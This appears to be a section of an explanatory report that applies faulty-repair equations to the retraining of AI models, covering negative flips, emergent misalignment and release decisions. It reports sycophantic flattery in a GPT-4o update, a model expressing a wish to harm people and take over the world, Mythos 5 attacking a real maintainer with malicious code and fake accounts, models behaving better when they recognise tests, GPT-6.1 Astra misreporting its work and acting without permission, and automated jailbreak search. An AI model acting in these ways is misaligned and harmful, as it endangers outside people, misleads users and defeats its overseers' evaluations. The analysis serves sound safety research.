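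Grantham-Philips and colleagues connect AI with such outages only indirectly. They report that organisations are rushing to repair flaws that AI tools have found, which can cause other problems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to repairs of this kind. One outage is not enough to calculate a rate of faulty repair, because that also requires the number of repairs that organisations installed without trouble.

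## Repairing AI models by retraining

A trained AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically, so there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. When a model misbehaves, developers train it further, add an instruction to the text it receives before each conversation, or install a filter that blocks bad requests and answers. The equations for faulty repair can describe this process, but their terms need new definitions, and some of their assumptions are harder to defend.

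### Faults in a trained model

In an AI model, a fault can be defined by its fail set, as a class of inputs that brings out one kind of bad behaviour. Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan a user describes with enthusiasm. Each undeserved compliment is a failure, and b is the rate at which such requests produce failures. The net removal per repair, k, is the number of these input classes that a repair eliminates minus the number it creates.

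Retraining an AI model can result in both kinds of faulty repair. If retraining stops the chatbot praising bad restaurant plans but not bad software plans, the repair is incomplete. If the chatbot starts to criticise good plans as well, the repair has introduced a fault.

If a filter blocks 90% of a model's bad answers, users see a tenth as many failures. The model still has as many faults as before, because the filter doesn't change its weights. The failures return when someone runs the model without the filter.

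### Answers that an update breaks

Researchers have measured the harm done by updates since at least 2020. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image recognition from that year, defines a negative flip as a test item that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test items that are negative flips.

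A change in the total score gives only the difference between the two kinds of flip. If the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 830, the update may have corrected 30 answers and broken none, or corrected 130 and broken 100. Failure times from ordinary software have the same limitation, since testers can get k from them but not its components. With an AI model, however, testers can put the same questions to both versions and count each kind of flip.

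Published rates may not be directly comparable because their denominators vary. With 100 broken answers, the 2020 definition gives 10%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 12.5%. The same paper tests whether signals available while a model is answering can predict which answers an update will break. As its title indicates, no signal works in every case, so testers cannot rely on any one signal to choose which answers to recheck.

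*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classifiers across tasks. It explains that ordinary regression testing is not feasible for these models because they do not divide into parts with separate functions. A programmer who changes the February rule can concentrate on testing dates, but a developer who retrains a model does not know which inputs to concentrate on.

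*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for language models in some combinations of update and task. Rates were higher when the new version was only slightly better overall. They were also high for summaries, which are scored on a continuous scale, so even a small drop can count as a flip. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points while the negative flip rate was 10.3%. If that rate covers all questions, another 16.9% must have flipped from wrong to right. Training a small add-on to stay compatible with the old version cut the negative flip rate by 4.2 points.

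An update can break an answer that it was not meant to change. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes one way this happens in image classifiers. A model picks the category with the highest score, and the margin is the correct category's lead over the next. When developers add new categories, margins can shrink, and a slight shift during training is then enough to put a wrong category ahead.

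*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) comes closer to measuring β. The researchers teach a model one changed fact, then recheck facts the model knew before the update. They sample up to 30 facts at each of five distances from the changed fact, where distance is the number of links between related facts. They also ask 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage to the model. If one such update caused the model to get three of the other facts wrong, β would be at least 3.

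Negative flips can also prevent a model from ever running out of errors. Suppose a test has N questions and the model gets E of them wrong. If each update corrects a share u of the wrong answers and breaks a share v of the right ones, the new number of errors is

E − uE + v(N − E).

The number of errors stops changing when each update breaks as many answers as it corrects, at E = vN/(u + v). In the example with 130 corrections and 100 broken answers, u is 0.65 and v is 0.125. The errors fall from 200 to 170, then to 163 and 162, and level off at 161. If k were constant, a positive value would mean that failures eventually end, but here k shrinks toward zero while errors remain. Better training methods could lower v, but the errors disappear only if v falls to zero.

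### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished installing the update on a Friday. On Sunday night it added instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

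The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal (the score that training tries to raise), which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault when combined. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1, each of three changes adds another signal with a weight of 0.4, and the model flatters when the main signal makes up less than half of the total weight. The main signal's share is 71% after one change, 56% after two and 45% after all three, so the model starts to flatter only after the third change. Adding up the values of k for the separate changes would miss this fault.

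OpenAI also failed to catch the sycophancy before release. The standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update. The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' approval.

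Retraining a model to stop flattering users can introduce a new fault, a failure to change wrong answers when given good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two situations. In the first, the model has answered correctly and the user objects without offering new information, so the model should keep its answer. In the second, the model has answered incorrectly and the user supplies relevant evidence, so the model should change its answer. A model that never changes its answer would pass every test of the first kind and fail every test of the second, so developers who test only for unwarranted agreement could mistake stubbornness for a successful repair.

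### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code in 2025. When they asked it unrelated questions, it expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

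The intention implied by the examples seems to matter more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The reported size of the effect also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards to show interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

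Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would threaten the person with a gun.

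The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights. The DeepSeek copies trained on insecure code scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below those trained on secure code.

Misalignment also appeared late in training. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 steps, with no significant sign of misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Shorter training may therefore add fewer faults, much as smaller repairs to the Linux kernel need fewer follow-up fixes.

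These experiments show how far the effects of training can spread, but they do not give a value for β, because teaching a model to write insecure code is not a repair. Schreiber and Goldstein also measure the difference between training on insecure code and training on secure code, which leaves out any damage that both cause. That shared damage is more relevant to estimating β. They cite Rim and colleagues, who found that even harmless training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one group of models.

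Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data act on the same small set of internal patterns, which the model had before the training. Blocking those patterns throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one trained model to another. In its experiments, a model behaved worse on prompts whose internal representations were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour.

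The disagreement affects where testers should look for new faults. If the location of faults depends on closeness to the training data, testers can concentrate on prompts similar to that data. If a shared pattern is responsible, a narrow repair could cause failures almost anywhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, because each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

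### Repairs that remove many failures at once

A shared cause can also make repair easier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gave models 12 kinds of narrow, harmful training, then retrained them on 12 kinds of good data, covering all 144 combinations. Most kinds of good data reduced broad misbehaviour to a low rate, whichever harmful training had caused it. If bad behaviour in eight areas has one cause and a single retraining removes that cause, k is 8. This resembles efficient debugging, in which one repair removes several faults.

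A repair made by retraining may not last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. But after the researchers removed a superficial difference between the good and bad training data, while keeping the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. If one round of training removes eight faults and another restores them, the average k over the two rounds is zero. The paper suggests that some of the reported misalignment may reflect quirks of the data and the tests, which would also cast doubt on the apparent repairs.

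*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a repair that penalises changes to certain internal features during training. The penalty prevents broad misalignment for one pass through the data. With further passes, the bad behaviour gradually returns even when the penalty is strong, because the model can learn to produce it in another way.

Another repair looks complete on one test and partial on another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, then adjusted its internal activity towards honesty as it wrote each answer. The table gives results for the two versions of this adjustment, StTP and StMP.

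| | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful training | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After the harmful training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| After repair with StTP | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| After repair with StMP | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The repairs eliminated only 41% and 49% of the misaligned answers. A developer who looked only at honesty would still conclude that the repaired model was better than the original.

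### Better behaviour under test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

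In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, with filters against hacking turned off. In each challenge, the model had a permitted target but could also attack outsiders, such as the maintainers of public software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

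| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The fall from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models is consistent with successful repair. However, the later models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits they have been given. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the fall.

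The equations show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a model with n faults recognises a share q of tests and behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rates are then

(1 − q)bn in tests and bn in real use.

With 100 faults, each causing b = 0.02 failures per hour, the model fails twice an hour on average. A repair that removes 90 of the faults lowers the rate to 0.2 an hour, both in testing and in use. A repair that removes no faults but lets the model recognise 90% of tests, and avoid failing in them, also lowers the rate in testing to 0.2 an hour, but real users still see two failures an hour.

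A series of such repairs can look like perfect debugging. Suppose each repair lowers the failure rate in tests by 1% but removes no faults. After ten repairs, the model fails 1.81 times an hour in tests, compared with 1.80 if each repair had removed one of the 100 faults. An analyst would estimate k at about 1 when it is zero. The difference becomes clear only later. After 50 repairs, the rates are 1.21 and 1.00 failures an hour.

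The same formula shows how much test awareness it would take to explain Mythos 5.1's improvement. The next table gives the observed rate of 0.3% divided by 1 − q.

| Share of tests in which recognition prevents an attack, q | Implied attack rate without recognition |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

Awareness alone could explain the whole fall from 60% only if it prevented attacks in 99.5% of tests. If it prevented them in 90% of tests, the attack rate in the other 10% would still have fallen from 60% to 3%. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, although its size is uncertain.

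Testers cannot determine q from a model's writing alone. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the internal activity of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it.

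A model may attack more freely if it believes its targets are simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people.

The failure rate can also rise because a model becomes more capable. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but according to its written reasoning, this was mainly because of practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also mostly stopped because of obstacles, while the other models mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If a later model can overcome the obstacles, b rises even though the number of faults stays the same. The increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra is therefore not clear evidence that retraining added faults.

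Järviniemi and colleagues also tested an instruction as a repair. They restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation of the original incident and edited the summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model continued the attack every time. Adding a section that told it not to attack was an incomplete repair, since the model still continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). Developers would normally put such an instruction in the user's request or the opening instructions, where it might work better.

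Records from outside planned alignment tests can help if someone searches them thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models broke into real systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. In most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

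### Rejecting a bad update

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision.

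After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other measures looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with that promise. The company compared the new model with its predecessor separately on different behaviours, so gains in ability did not offset the losses in honesty.

Rejecting bad updates before they reach users raises the average k. Suppose seven in ten candidate updates each remove a net three faults, and the other three each add a net five. If the developer releases them all, k averages 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 per candidate. A rejected update counts as zero because users keep the old version, so the average rises to 2.1 if tests stop every bad update and to 1.5 if they stop 60% of the bad ones.

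Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad update will pass the tests. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer tries 20 independent bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the passing version again on prompts they did not use to choose it.

### Counting faults without clear boundaries

The fail set of the February program is a definite list of years, but an analyst has some choice in where to draw the boundaries of a fault in an AI model. For example, attacks on software maintainers could count as one fault or as 100, one for each simulated scenario.

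How finely the classes are divided makes little difference to failure forecasts. Dividing every class into ten equal parts multiplies a and k by ten and divides b by ten, which leaves the failure curve unchanged.

Dividing faults unevenly can change the sign of k. Suppose retraining removes flattery about business plans but makes the model refuse justified corrections. If each counts as one fault, k = 1 − 1 = 0. If another analyst divides the refusals into separate faults for history, science and law, the same update has k = 1 − 3 = −2. Whether an update falls below the threshold at k = 0 therefore depends on how the analyst divides the faults.

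Analysts can define k on a fixed set of tests. Each item that the model fails counts as one fault, and k is the number of items an update corrects minus the number it breaks. Two analysts who use the same tests and scoring rules will then get the same value. They can also weight the items by how often similar requests occur in real use, or by the harm a failure would do.

Under this definition, the items can still depend on one another. In the branching calculation for ordinary software, random variation partly averages out over many separate lines of faults. But a single update to a model can change its tone in every conversation and flip hundreds of answers together. A 1,000-item test may then provide little more information about that change than a 20-item test.

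A fixed test set also misses faults it does not cover. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update could have shown a positive k even as sycophancy, which was not tested, got worse. Once a model passes every item in a set, k on that set cannot be positive, even if a later update removes many faults elsewhere.

If developers train on the test items, k will overstate the improvement. They can check for this by keeping half of the failing prompts out of training. Suppose a model fails 100 prompts and developers retrain it on 50 of them. If it then passes 45 of those but only 20 of the other 50, the repair has removed 90% of the failures it targeted and 40% of similar ones. The 40% figure is the better guide to the improvement users will see.

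Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users and testers rarely try. Suppose one conversation in ten million triggers a fault by chance. A test with 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker whose automated search succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of finding it within 5,000. The attacker can then use the same input repeatedly, so b rises sharply although the model has not changed.

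Such searches work even against the best-defended models. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in these models, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards for many different requests. An update can also make a model easier to attack without making any ordinary answer wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the old version withstood small hostile changes to an input but the new version does not. A fixed set of ordinary questions would not detect this loss, so testers also have to repeat the attacks after each update.
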